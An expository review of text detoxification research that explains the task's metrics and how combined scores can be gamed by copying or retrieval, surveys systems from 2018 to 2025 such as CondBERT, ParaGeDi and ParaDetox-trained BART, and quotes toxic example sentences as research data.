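# Toxicity Reduction and Meaning Preservation in Automatic Text Detoxification

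## The task, its scores and the ways to fail

Text detoxification automatically rewrites a toxic message as a non-toxic one with the same meaning. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), the web page of a research competition, gives a mild example in which "what a chicken cr*p excuse for a reason" becomes "what a bad excuse for a reason". The new version removes the vulgarity but keeps the criticism. Researchers usually treat the task as a kind of text style transfer, a branch of natural language processing whose systems change the wording of a text without changing its content, for instance by making informal text formal.

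The word "toxic" has no settled definition. The PAN competition covered only obscene and rude vocabulary, while other projects include insults, hate speech, sarcasm or condescension. The choice matters because rude words are easier to remove than contempt that is part of a sentence's meaning.

One use of detoxification is to help people before they post. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language*, suggested detecting toxicity while a user types and offering a milder version, which the user can refuse. A moderation system may not give that choice. In March 2026 the gaming platform Roblox announced that it would rephrase profanity in live chat, which its filter had until then replaced with rows of hash marks. According to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), the hash marks were hard to follow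 and interrupted play. ARY News' *Roblox launches AI chat filter to rephrase offensive language* (2026) gives the example of "Hurry TF up!", which now appears as "Hurry up!" with a notice to everyone in the chat. Arshadi Soufiani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying Toxic Communication*, built a prototype for office chat but have not yet connected it to Slack or Microsoft Teams.

The other use of detoxification is with language models. A rewriter can clean a chatbot's answer before the user sees it, which Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, calls "post-generation safety editing", or it can clean the text on which a model will train. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), a paper on training data, warns of a difficulty that runs through the whole subject: aggressive intervention can damage meaning, and cautious intervention can leave subtle toxicity in place.

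### The formal definition

Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, define a text style transfer model, for a set of styles S and a collection of texts D, as a function

α : S × S × D → D

The function takes a source style, a target style and a source text x, and returns a rewrite y. In detoxification the source style is toxic and the target style is non-toxic. The rewrite must meet three conditions:

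- **Style:** σ(x) ≠ σ(y), and σ(y) is the target style, where σ is a style classifier.
- **Content:** δ(x, y) ≥ t_δ, where δ measures the similarity of content and t_δ is a threshold.
- **Fluency:** ψ(y) ≥ t_ψ, where ψ measures how natural the rewrite is and t_ψ is a second threshold.

The definition requires the style to change completely, but content and fluency only have to stay above a minimum. Some loss of meaning is therefore allowed, and whoever sets the threshold t_δ for the task decides how much. A rewrite that barely clears the threshold counts as equally successful as a perfect one.

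A rewrite that meets all three conditions may not exist. In *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) hired crowd workers to rewrite toxic sentences. They give the example "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" and argue that removing the insult would substantially change the sense, because the insult is the content. A text like this, whose message is itself toxic, is non-detoxifiable.

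### What the scores measure

In practice researchers replace the three conditions with three scores, usually between 0 and 1.

Style accuracy (STA) measures non-toxicity and normally comes from a toxicity classifier, a model trained on texts that people have labelled as toxic or not. The classifier outputs the probability that a text is toxic, which is in effect a prediction of how people like those annotators would react. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the Perspective API, a widely used classifier, estimates the probability that readers would perceive a text as toxic. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) adds that each labelled dataset has an idiosyncratic definition of toxicity.

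Classifiers also make plain mistakes. The one that Dementieva and colleagues trained for Russian in 2021 reached an F1 of 0.83, and the one that Logacheva and colleagues used to select English sentences reached 0.76. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged; 1 is perfect.) All such errors carry over into STA.

Content similarity (SIM) measures how much of the original meaning survives. It is usually computed from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A model learns to produce these lists so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Closeness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

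How much meaning an embedding captures depends on how it is built. Dementieva and colleagues in 2021 averaged the embeddings of the words in a sentence, which gives "the moderator insulted the user" and "the user insulted the moderator" a similarity of exactly 1. Later models, including the multilingual one in the 2024 competition, take word order into account, but they can still rate sentences as similar in meaning when only the wording is similar.

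Fluency (FL) is the score for how natural and correct the rewrite reads. Early work often used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, objected that perplexity has no upper bound and that unnatural sentences made of common words tend to score well on it. They used a classifier trained on human judgements of grammar instead. (The 2024 competition put closeness to a human-written rewrite in this place.)

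The joint score (J) combines the three. For a test set of n toxic texts x₁ … xₙ with rewrites y₁ … yₙ,

J = (1/n) · Σᵢ STA(yᵢ) · SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) · FL(yᵢ)

The evaluator multiplies the three scores for each text and averages the products over the test set. In the original version by Krishna and colleagues, STA and FL are yes-or-no judgements on each sentence, so a rewrite that the classifier still labels toxic scores zero, however well it preserves the meaning. Other researchers use the classifier's probability instead. Neither version includes the thresholds from the formal definition.

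### How systems fail

A system fails by copying when it returns the input unchanged or nearly unchanged, which keeps all of the meaning and all of the toxicity. Researchers include deliberate copying in their comparisons as a baseline, usually called "Duplicate", that any real system should beat.

Deletion is the removal of toxic words or whole phrases along with the meaning they carried. The crude form removes any word on a banned list. Dementieva and colleagues point out that no list is complete, since people keep coining insults and adding new prefixes and suffixes to old ones. They also found that deletion preserves content quite well, except where the toxic word matters to the overall meaning. Removing the toxic words from "Hurry TF up!" loses only emphasis, while removing them from "chicken cr*p excuse" loses the judgment of the excuse.

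A system can also change or invent content. One of the rewriting methods in Park's study turned "That was a dumb comment" into "That was a thoughtful comment", changing the criticism to praise but leaving the rest of the rebuke in place. Invented content can be harder to notice because it tends to read well. In an example from Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues, the input is "If you can't meet deadlines, maybe this project is too much for you." The rewrite courteously proposes to discuss adjusting the scope or providing additional support, which the original writer never offered. The writer could delete this offer if the rewrite were shown as a suggestion, but an automatic filter would send it under the writer's name.

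Implicit toxicity is hostility or contempt expressed without rude words, for example through sarcasm, insinuation or stereotype. A banned-word list therefore gives a system nothing to delete. The PAN competition excluded sarcasm and passive aggression because it is hard to make their intent non-toxic by rewriting them. A system can also leave hostility behind by removing only the swear word. Park calls the result residual harm and gives the example of an edited sentence that reads "You're a waste of space."

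### A worked example

The following table applies the scores to four rewrites of the sentence about the excuse. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Rewrite | STA | SIM | FL | Average of the three | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: "what a chicken cr*p excuse for a reason" | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Deletion: "what a excuse for a reason" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
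| Unrelated polite sentence: "thank you for your help" | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Good rewrite: "what a bad excuse for a reason" | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Both methods rank the good rewrite first, but the average misranks weaker outputs. The copy changes nothing and still averages 0.67, because two perfect or near-perfect scores make up for a very low one. Suppose a fifth system makes a clumsy but real attempt at a rewrite and scores 0.70 for style, 0.65 for similarity and 0.60 for fluency. Its average is 0.65, below both the copy and the thank-you note. Its product is 0.27, more than five times theirs, because a single score near zero makes the whole product small.

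J multiplies the three scores for each text before averaging over the test set. Averaging first can give a much higher result. Suppose a system copies half of its inputs and answers the other half with "thank you for your help". Its average STA is 0.525, its average SIM 0.525 and its average FL 0.975. The product of those averages is 0.27, which looks like the score of a system that does rewrite its inputs, but clumsily. Its J is only 0.05.

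Krishna and colleagues showed that this could happen with real data. They built a system for a formality task that copied its input 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style. When they averaged each score over the test set and then took the geometric mean, this system got 58.9 out of 100, slightly above two serious contemporary systems at 58.7 and 58.5. On J it got only 7.3, compared with 20.0 and 18.6 for the serious systems. Of the 23 style transfer papers they surveyed, only three reported absolute performance with scores combined sentence by sentence.

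However, the product penalises an unchanged copy only when the classifier detects the toxicity. If the classifier rates a sarcastic toxic remark 0.90 non-toxic (another invented number), a copy with perfect similarity and a fluency of 0.95 scores 0.86, higher than the good rewrite in the table.

### The exchange rate inside the product

Combining the scores into a single number fixes how much meaning a system may give up for a given reduction in toxicity. When the scores are multiplied, a perfectly fluent rewrite with STA 0.9 and SIM 0.6 gets 0.54, and so does one with STA 0.6 and SIM 0.9. The first is probably harmless but has lost a good part of the message, while the second is faithful but may well still offend. The operator of a children's game and an adult revising a letter of complaint would likely prefer different rewrites.

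If a system loses a tenth of its SIM, raising its STA by a ninth offsets the loss, whatever its starting scores. How much each score affects the ranking therefore depends on how widely it varies. If nearly all rewrites have a SIM between 0.85 and 0.95 while their STA ranges from 0.05 to 0.99, the toxicity classifier determines most of the ranking.

Krishna and colleagues had a good reason to multiply the scores, since a system should do well on all of them at once, and they checked that their sham system failed. They did not derive the formula by asking people how much meaning they would give up for more politeness.

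Park's experiment gives an idea of how much can hang on the choice. The same language model rewrote 30 toxic posts in two ways, once with an instruction to change only the marked harmful words and once with freedom to recast the sentence. Park then scored each rewrite with a weighted sum,

Q = λ · (reduction in toxicity) + (1 − λ) · (similarity)

The narrow edit won on 86.7% of the posts with all the weight on similarity (λ = 0), on 43.3% at λ = 0.4 and on 23.3% with all the weight on toxicity (λ = 1), although the texts were the same throughout. Park does not claim that any value of λ approximates human judgement. J also involves a choice of weights, because it is a product whose logarithm is a sum that weights STA, SIM and FL equally.

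### Two senses of meaning

Even if researchers agreed on how much meaning to give up for a given reduction in toxicity, they would still have to define "meaning". It can refer only to what a message asserts or requests, or it can also include the speaker's attitude and intent, such as contempt, impatience, or a wish to warn or to wound. Bhan and colleagues want a rewrite to preserve the "non-toxic meaning", which assumes that one can separate the toxic part of a meaning from the rest. Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues count intent as content, along with facts and requests. A rewrite that drops the speaker's contempt has therefore succeeded if contempt belongs to the toxic part, but has lost some of the meaning if contempt belongs to the intent.

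Literal and intended meaning differ most in sarcasm. "Sure, let's ignore the data again like we did last quarter" is literally a proposal to ignore the data, but coworkers would understand it as criticism. Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues give the rewrite as "I'm concerned we may be underusing last quarter's data in this decision" and describe the substantive criticism as intact. The rewrite does keep the general complaint behind the sarcasm, but it gets a fact wrong. The original accuses the team of having ignored data last quarter, while the rewrite says the team may be underusing last quarter's data now.

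Human raters sometimes prefer a rewrite that keeps the speaker's attitude. Park showed 31 raters two rewrites of "You're a liar and a fraud". One still questioned the person's honesty in softer words, and the other mentioned a possible misunderstanding and offered to clear it up. The raters preferred the first by 23 to 8. Yet the reference rewrites in this field often leave the attitude out, with no explanation given. One of the PAN competition's examples reduces "delete the page and sh*t up" to "delete the page". This keeps the whole request, but a rater who thinks the speaker also meant to silence somebody will find half the message missing.

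## Rewriting without paired examples, 2018 to 2021

The most direct way to train a rewriter is to show it thousands of toxic sentences, each paired with a good rewrite, just as engineers train translation systems on translated documents. No such collection existed in 2018, because people seldom publish an insult together with its polite version. *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (dos Santos, Melnyk and Padhi, 2018) therefore used a set of offensive sentences and a set of inoffensive ones, with no known pairs between them. Most later systems up to 2021 did the same.

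Paying people to write the missing pairs looked unpromising. Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, asked five crowd workers to rewrite each of 500 toxic sentences. Only 427 of the 2,500 answers (17.1%) contained a rewrite that differed from the original and that the worker had not marked as impossible. Some sentences contained only insults or threats, and some workers were careless. One worker rewrote a jibe about an incompetent elected "buffoon" as "you could find out more about it."

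Researchers can train a classifier on unpaired toxic and neutral sentences, then use it to check whether a rewrite is neutral. But unpaired data doesn't identify which neutral sentence has the same meaning as a given toxic one. The input is the only text certain to have the right meaning, so researchers had to use closeness to the input as a proxy for preserved meaning. A system trained mainly for closeness tends to copy the input, while one trained mainly to be classified as neutral can produce any neutral sentence, regardless of the input's meaning.

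### The round trip

Melnyk and colleagues used an existing offensive-language classifier to sort Twitter posts and sentences from political discussions on Reddit into offensive and inoffensive sets. The Twitter training data contained 58,642 offensive and 1,962,224 inoffensive texts. Their system has an encoder, which converts the input sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which uses those lists to write a new sentence in the style specified by a label. A mechanism called attention lets the decoder use individual words of the input as it writes. A classifier then estimates the style of the result.

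Training adjusts the networks to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong their output is. Let x be a sentence in style s, x′ its rewrite in the opposite style s′, and x″ the result of converting x′ back into style s. The loss is the sum of five terms, where p is a probability from the decoder and C one from the classifier:

- −log p(x | x, s), which is low when the decoder reproduces x in its own style
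- −log p(x | x′, s), which is low when the decoder can recover x from the rewrite
- −log C(s′ | x′), which is low when the rewrite has the new style
- −log C(s | x″), which is low when the returned sentence has the old style again
- −log C(s | x), which trains the classifier on the labelled originals

The recovery term, called the back-transfer loss, protects the content. If the rewrite of a complaint about the rent no longer mentions rent, the decoder is unlikely to recover the complaint. But x is easiest to recover from an exact copy of itself, and only the classifier's score for x′ penalizes copying. The easiest way to keep all the terms low is to copy most of the sentence and replace the few words that affect the classifier's score.

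An experiment that removed parts of the system supports this reading. On Twitter, the full system reached a style accuracy of 99.63%, a content similarity of 0.947 and a perplexity of 163. Without attention and the back-transfer loss, style accuracy rose to 100%, but content similarity fell to 0.876 and perplexity rose to 752. Melnyk and colleagues explain that both components encourage the decoder to copy words from the input and without them the system only has to satisfy the classifier.

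The 99.63% figure is less impressive than it looks because the same classifier labeled the training texts and scored the test outputs. The researchers did this for consistency, but it means the system had learned to avoid whatever that classifier detects.

The system typically erred by replacing swear words with "big" almost everywhere, producing sentences like "you 're big pathetic". The back-transfer loss may have contributed, since a fixed stand-in is easy to turn back into the original swear word. Other substitutions read better but changed the meaning, as when "bros before hoes" became "bros before money". Melnyk and colleagues acknowledged that such methods work only where changing or removing a few words solves the problem, and fail when someone uses ordinary words offensively.

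### Deletion, retrieval and the first Russian results

Two much simpler methods need no trained rewriter. Deletion removes any word that appears on a list of banned words. It tends to leave some toxicity, because toxic words missing from the list remain and ordinary words can also be hostile. Retrieval replaces the input with the most similar sentence from a collection of neutral texts. This almost always changes the content, because the collection will rarely contain a polite version of the input.

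Dementieva and colleagues used both as baselines in their 2021 study of Russian, with 10,000 toxic sentences from social networks as the test set. They compared them with CondBERT, which replaces toxic words, and with detoxGPT, a Russian language model that they had trained further on 200 toxic sentences and their own rewrites. Their combined score is the geometric mean of style accuracy, content similarity and the inverse of perplexity:

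GM = (STA · SIM · 1/PPL)^(1/3)

In an extended version of the study, four of the researchers also rated outputs for 200 hand-picked sentences. The table gives their ratings of content next to the automatic scores.

| Method | STA | SIM | Content, human raters | Perplexity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 0.00 | 1.00 | not rated | 146 | 0.05 |
| Delete | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 264 | 0.10 |
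| Retrieve | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 66 | 0.22 |
| CondBERT, best version | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 210 | 0.14 |
| detoxGPT, largest version | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 37 | 0.23 |

Deletion and retrieval are the two extremes. After deletion, the classifier still rated nearly three quarters of the sentences toxic. In one, a parent threatens to beat a daughter to death with a stick if she dresses in a certain way. The system removed the obscenity but left the threat. Retrieval returned neutral sentences nine times out of ten, but their content was unpredictable. For "I'm adding you to the list of buttheads", it returned a suggestion to make some list public.

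Yet retrieval had the best combined score of the baselines, and only the largest detoxGPT beat it. One reason is the content score, which compares averaged word embeddings. The retrieval system picks its neutral text in nearly the same way, with embeddings from the same source. The system was therefore searching more than 130,000 neutral texts for the one that would do best on almost exactly the measure that later graded it. Only 7% of the words overlapped between inputs and outputs, and the human raters put content at 0.08, but the similarity score was 0.85. The raters found just four of the 200 retrieved sentences to be non-toxic, faithful and at least partly fluent. (They found deletion the most acceptable of the methods, though it averaged only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

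Perplexity mattered even more than style. Inside the cube root, retrieval's fluency term is 4.0 times deletion's, its style term is 3.4 times deletion's, and its content term is 0.89 times deletion's. Retrieved sentences are fluent because a person wrote them, whereas deletion leaves gaps. Replacing the automatic content scores with the raters' scores lowers retrieval from 0.22 to about 0.103 and deletion to about 0.096, so retrieval still scores slightly higher despite discarding nearly all of the content. This comparison is rough because the two evaluations used different sets of sentences.

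The result for detoxGPT is somewhat suspect for the same reason. It had the lowest perplexity in the table, but the raters gave it 0.62 for fluency, the worst of the five systems they judged, because it often added irrelevant words after the main sentence. When the researchers gave the smallest version no examples and only an instruction to paraphrase, it reached a style accuracy of 0.93 by producing texts that were unrelated to the input and happened to be mostly inoffensive.

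### Squeezing a comment through one vector

Laugier and colleagues kept the round-trip method from 2018 but started from T5, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text to turn one text into another. They took their toxic and civil sentences from Civil Comments, a set of two million comments from about 50 English-language news sites. They split the comments into sentences and kept those that a classifier scored above 0.9 or below 0.1 for toxicity, which left about 90,000 toxic and 5.7 million civil sentences for training.

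Their model, CAE-T5, is trained on two tasks. In the first, the researchers hide 15% of the words in a sentence and train the model to restore the original, given a code for the sentence's style. In the second, the round trip, the model rewrites the sentence in the opposite style and learns to recover the original from its own rewrite. Training uses no classifier, so only the style code steers the model towards civil language.

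In an ordinary T5, the decoder has access to every word of the input. Laugier and colleagues removed that access because it tied the output too closely to the input, and compressed the whole comment into a single vector. This prevents simple copying but makes lost content likely, because details that don't fit into the vector are gone and a fluent language model will fill the gap with something plausible. When they checked 100 outputs by hand, 34% contained hallucinated material unrelated to the input, and 17% continued with related but unnecessary content. Hallucination was more common with longer comments, as one would expect if the vector is the bottleneck.

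CAE-T5 also reversed opinions. It changed "this is absolutely the most idiotic post" into a comment calling the post the most important thing the writer had read in the thread. Laugier and colleagues suspect this happens because toxic comments in the training data also tend to be negative, so a model that learns to make comments civil also learns to make them supportive. When the training text is unpaired, any other difference between the toxic and civil comments, such as topic, opinion or length, can be learned as part of the "style".

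On a combined score like the Russian one, CAE-T5 came first with 0.466, ahead of the human rewrites at 0.404. This was again due to perplexity. The human rewrites were better on style (82% against 75%) and content similarity (74% against 70%), but the model's perplexity was lower (5.2 against 9.2). Civil comments picked at random scored 0.311, above an earlier neural system at 0.242, even though that system was 98% accurate on style and kept far more of the content.

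Human ratings were less encouraging. Each system rewrote 100 toxic comments, and five crowd workers rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 for style, fluency and content. A rewrite counted as successful if it scored at least 4 on all three. CAE-T5 succeeded on 13% of the comments and the older systems on 5 or 6%.

### Replacing only the toxic words

Some systems edit only part of a sentence instead of regenerating all of it. In *Towards A Friendly Online Community* (2020), Tran, Zhang and Soleymani restricted edits to offensive words, which their system found with a fixed vocabulary. CondBERT works in a similar way but learns its list of words from separate collections of toxic and neutral sentences. Dementieva and colleagues tested it for Russian, and *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (2021), by David Dale and colleagues, presented it for English along with a second system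 called ParaGeDi.

CondBERT finds toxic words with a classifier that ignores word order. The classifier gives each word in the vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a sentence and converts the sum into a probability that the sentence is toxic. Words that occur mostly in toxic sentences get high weights. CondBERT masks every word whose weight exceeds a threshold, which turns "I hate reading this shit" into "I hate reading this [MASK]".

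BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words from the words on both sides, then proposes candidates for the gap, such as "things", "material" or "texts". To improve these guesses, the researchers trained BERT further on the toxic and non-toxic texts, labelled by style. They lower the scores of candidates with high toxicity weights and favour those that resemble the deleted word. A single gap can take several words.

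CondBERT is unlikely to introduce a new topic because it leaves most of the sentence unchanged. Its errors tend to be in the meaning of the replaced word, since BERT predicts replacements mostly from the context, and many words fit a context without meaning the same thing. The conference slides *Filtering and paraphrasing toxic utterances in dialogue systems* (Dale, 2021) give the example "this whole article is bullshit". CondBERT changes it to "this whole article is considered incomplete", which is still a criticism, but Mask&Infill, an earlier system of the same type that came from work on sentiment, calls the article "compelling".

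Dementieva and colleagues tested CondBERT with two versions of BERT and found that the larger one preserved more meaning but removed less toxicity. Raters gave the larger model's outputs 0.60 for both style and content, and the smaller model's 0.76 for style and 0.53 for content. The researchers suggest that the larger model finds closer synonyms, which keep more of the meaning and more of the offence. For example, it changed "sick bastard" to "sick" followed by a homophobic slur.

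Because CondBERT gives each word a fixed weight, it also misses hostile phrases made up of harmless words. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022), which introduced a later system, gives an example in which CondBERT kept the phrase "ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton", which alludes to slavery without using a rude word. ParaGeDi cleaned up the grammar but also kept the reference to cotton.

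### Steering a paraphraser

ParaGeDi rewrites the whole sentence with a T5 model trained to paraphrase. On its own, this model would reproduce the meaning of the input, including any insults. A smaller language model, which can write in either a toxic or a neutral style, corrects the T5 model's word choices one at a time.

Dale illustrates the correction with "cmon man, the article was complete trash!" The system has written "Man, the article was a whole" and needs the next word. The paraphraser gives "trash" a probability of 0.05 and "mess" 0.03. The style model gives "trash" 0.05 in toxic mode and 0.01 in neutral mode, and "mess" 0.03 and 0.06. The figures in the illustration come from multiplying the paraphraser's probability by the ratio of neutral to toxic:

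trash: 0.05 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.01

mess: 0.03 × 0.06 / 0.03 = 0.06

So "mess" wins. The actual system uses Bayes' theorem to turn the style model's two probabilities into the probability that the text so far is neutral. If both styles are equally likely at the outset, the probability for a first word w is

P(neutral | w) = P(w | neutral) / (P(w | neutral) + P(w | toxic))

This gives 0.17 for "trash" and 0.67 for "mess". For later words the calculation takes the whole text so far into account.

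The design has a clear advantage over CondBERT because the paraphraser's input includes the toxic word, so it can express the word's meaning another way. It can also restructure the sentence to fit the new wording, which helps fluency. But each small shift towards neutral vocabulary can change the sentence's meaning, and the paraphraser will continue fluently from the altered text. For example, it rewrote "No room for those stupid antics" as "There's no space for all those adversities", which is grammatical but refers to hardship instead of silly behaviour.

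For the human evaluation, Dale reports these averages:

| System | Meaning | Style | Naturalness | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask&Infill | 59% | 75% | 62% | 27% |
| CondBERT | 64% | 91% | 86% | 50% |
| ParaGeDi | 65% | 93% | 91% | 55% |

ParaGeDi and CondBERT removed toxicity far more reliably than they kept the meaning, and on meaning they barely improved on Mask&Infill. Dale concluded that more than half of the rewrites were acceptable, but the averages don't quite establish this. Each joint score equals the product of the other three scores in its row, to the nearest percentage point, and that product does not measure how many individual rewrites passed on all three. If the percentages are shares of sentences, the share that passed on all three could be anywhere from 49% to 65% for ParaGeDi and from 41% to 64% for CondBERT. The ranking of the two is therefore uncertain, though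 both are well ahead of Mask&Infill on style and naturalness.

Dale thought the systems were good enough to make suggestions to a human writer. For chatbots he still preferred filtering out toxic replies, and for Russian he called removing or bleeping bad words the safest method so far. He expected a large parallel corpus to improve quality, and ParaDetox supplied one for English the following year. Later papers still use CondBERT and ParaGeDi as baselines. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), for instance, tested them on hate speech.

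### Choosing which words to edit

Later work on replacement tried to find the toxic words in context. *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (2021) used a classifier to score the whole sentence. The method masks the word that contributes most to the score, scores the sentence again, and repeats until the probability of toxicity is below 0.25. MaRCo compares two copies of a language model, one trained further on toxic text and the other on non-toxic text, and edits the places where their predictions differ.

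In 2024, Bhan and colleagues took their approach from research on explaining classifiers. A counterfactual explanation of a decision is the smallest change to the input that would have reversed it. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant what income would have been sufficient. If the decision is that a text is toxic, making the smallest change that reverses it produces a detoxified text.

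Their system first estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's verdict. One of the techniques they tried, KernelSHAP, does this by hiding different combinations of words and recording how the output changes. The system then masks the most important words in turn, fills the gaps with a BERT-type model and searches through the resulting versions for the one with the lowest cost:

cost = −P(non-toxic) + 0.3 · ½ · (1 − cosine similarity to the input)

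The factor of 0.3 determines how much similarity counts relative to non-toxicity. A drop in similarity from 1 to 0 adds 0.15 to the score that the search minimizes, so a rewrite with nothing in common with the input is acceptable if it raises the probability of being non-toxic by more than 15 percentage points. The system preserves content mainly by editing few words. A final step reruns the search, focusing on the edits that mattered. In one example, the first version had replaced a swear word with "hell" and also, needlessly, "you" with "they".

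Bhan and colleagues compared their system with the three older ones on hard-to-detect hate comments (DynaHate), reports of everyday slights (microaggressions), and hateful posts from the Social Bias Frames collection. They measured style accuracy with a classifier that had not guided the rewriting. All figures are percentages.

| Texts | Score | CondBERT | ParaGeDi | MaRCo | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
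| DynaHate | STA | 92.3 | 89.9 | 70.2 | 82.9 |
| DynaHate | SIM | 68.8 | 71.2 | 68.4 | 86.4 |
| Microaggressions | STA | 98.1 | 91.6 | 82.1 | 95.1 |
| Microaggressions | SIM | 66.2 | 78.4 | 65.2 | 84.6 |
| Social Bias Frames | STA | 95.9 | 91.7 | 70.2 | 87.6 |
| Social Bias Frames | SIM | 75.6 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 90.2 |

The counterfactual system kept the most content on all three datasets, but on DynaHate it left more than twice as many texts toxic as CondBERT did. Preserving meaning depends more on which words change than on how many, so editing in place does not automatically protect it. On DynaHate, CondBERT scored 64.1 on a measure of how many words stay unchanged and ParaGeDi only 31.1, yet ParaGeDi's content similarity was slightly higher.

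A system that looks for the smallest change that satisfies a classifier may stop too early, or fool the classifier without removing the offence. Bhan and colleagues warn about unreliable classifiers and about people deliberately using the method to fool them. They also asked five people to rank the outputs for 20 texts from each dataset by toxicity. CondBERT's outputs were ranked least toxic on DynaHate and on the microaggressions, matching the automatic scores. Nobody rated how well the outputs preserved meaning, so the evidence that the counterfactual system does this better comes from embedding similarity, and a score of the same kind had already guided its search.

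## Human-written rewrites and the rules behind them, 2021 to 2025

In 2021, some of the researchers behind CondBERT and ParaGeDi began to collect the missing pairs of toxic sentences and human rewrites. Dementieva, Ustyantsev and colleagues released the pilot corpus in *parallel detoxification dataset*. It has 1,108 toxic sentences with up to four rewrites each. In one pair, "all you trump clowns are seriously messed up" becomes a remark that Trump's voters are seriously misled, which is more polite but makes a different accusation. Human writers have to decide how much of an insult belongs to the message, and a model trained on their pairs learns those decisions. The writers' instructions therefore determine much of the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving meaning before training starts.

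### The ParaDetox procedure

For ParaDetox, Logacheva and colleagues hired crowd workers both to write the rewrites and to check them. They took 7,000 sentences each from Reddit, Twitter and Jigsaw, a public collection of comments with toxicity labels. The sentences were 5 to 20 words long, and a classifier had rated each one toxic with a confidence above 0.8. The work had three steps:

1. Three workers received each sentence and had to rewrite it "so that it does not sound offensive and its meaning stays the same". They could also answer "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason: the text was meaningless, it was not offensive, or removing the offence would change the meaning.
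2. Other workers compared each rewrite with its original and answered yes or no to "Do these sentences mean the same?"
3. If a rewrite passed, workers then judged whether it contained any offence or swear words.

Three to five workers answered each checking question. The researchers combined the answers using a statistical method that gives more weight to workers who often agree with the others, and accepted only results with confidence above 90%. The 2022 Russian corpus came from the same three steps with a similar threshold, according to *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025).

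The researchers paid writers for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for the answer "I can't rewrite" only if at least one other worker gave the same answer. They banned anyone who submitted a copy of the input. An unrelated polite sentence would earn nothing because it would fail the meaning check.

The result was 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences for $811.55, or about $0.07 per sentence. *Text Detoxification* (2025) calls such data prohibitively expensive, which is hard to reconcile with that price. Its claim that manual rewriting does not ensure quality has more support. Three attempts at each of 21,000 sentences make about 63,000 answers, including refusals, and only a third became accepted rewrites.

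### What counted as the same meaning

Nobody told the writers to edit as little as possible, but they made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average. The average length fell from 12.1 to 10.4 words, so many of the changes were probably deletions. Some writers overcorrected and replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms.

Many rewrites that lose some of the original meaning still pass a yes-or-no check on whether the meaning is preserved. In one accepted pair, "so why would anyone believe this moron?" becomes "so why would anyone believe this person?" The rewrite still expresses disbelief but no longer gives the reason for it. In another, "now i feel like an a*s" becomes "now i feel bad", which drops the embarrassment.

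Later instructions were more explicit. In *MultiParaDetox*, Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko (2024) extended the procedure to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. They told workers comparing meanings that one sentence could be offensive while the other gave the same information in a neutral tone. They told workers checking for offence that an inoffensive text may still contain criticism. People writing the Ukrainian and Spanish rewrites also had to keep the positive or negative sentiment of the original. These rules treat information and criticism as part of the meaning and insults as part of the tone.

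The rules still left room for interpretation. The corpus has two rewrites of a Spanish post that describes the country as "going to s**t". One says that things are going very badly, and the other makes a stronger claim than the original, that nothing can save the country. Three native speakers per language checked 100 random pairs and found fewer than 10% unsuitable. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.85 for Russian, 0.90 for Ukrainian and 0.67 for Spanish.

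### What models gained from the pairs

Logacheva and colleagues used the pairs to train BART, a language model that turns one text into another. Without this training, BART copied its input. Six researchers then judged outputs for 200 test sentences, with three judgements per output. The last column gives the share of sentences that met all three criteria.

| System | Non-toxic | Meaning kept | Fluent | All three |
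|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 78.5% | 44.5% | 36.5% | 21% |
| CondBERT | 93.5% | 25.0% | 61.5% | 15% |
| ParaGeDi | 93.0% | 41.5% | 87.0% | 37% |
| BART, trained on ParaDetox | 83.0% | 92.5% | 96.0% | 76% |
| BART, trained on found pairs | 75.0% | 70.5% | 96.0% | 50% |

The trained model doubled the success rate of the best older system, entirely because it preserved meaning better and wrote more fluently. It scored about ten points worse on toxicity than CondBERT and ParaGeDi, as one would expect from a model trained on light edits. Given "economies of venezuela, iraq, etc still shit", it wrote that they "are still bad", whereas ParaGeDi called them "still intact".

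The "found pairs" came from an existing collection of paraphrases. A filter picked out 500,000 pairs that seemed to match a toxic sentence with a neutral one. Workers checked 6,000 of these and approved 1,393. BART reached a joint score of 0.55 when trained on the approved pairs and 0.48 when trained on all 500,000, so human checking helped more than a larger dataset did. With 1,000 ParaDetox pairs it reached 0.62, close to the 0.68 it reached with the full ParaDetox set. The researchers warn that automatic scores are not always reliable.

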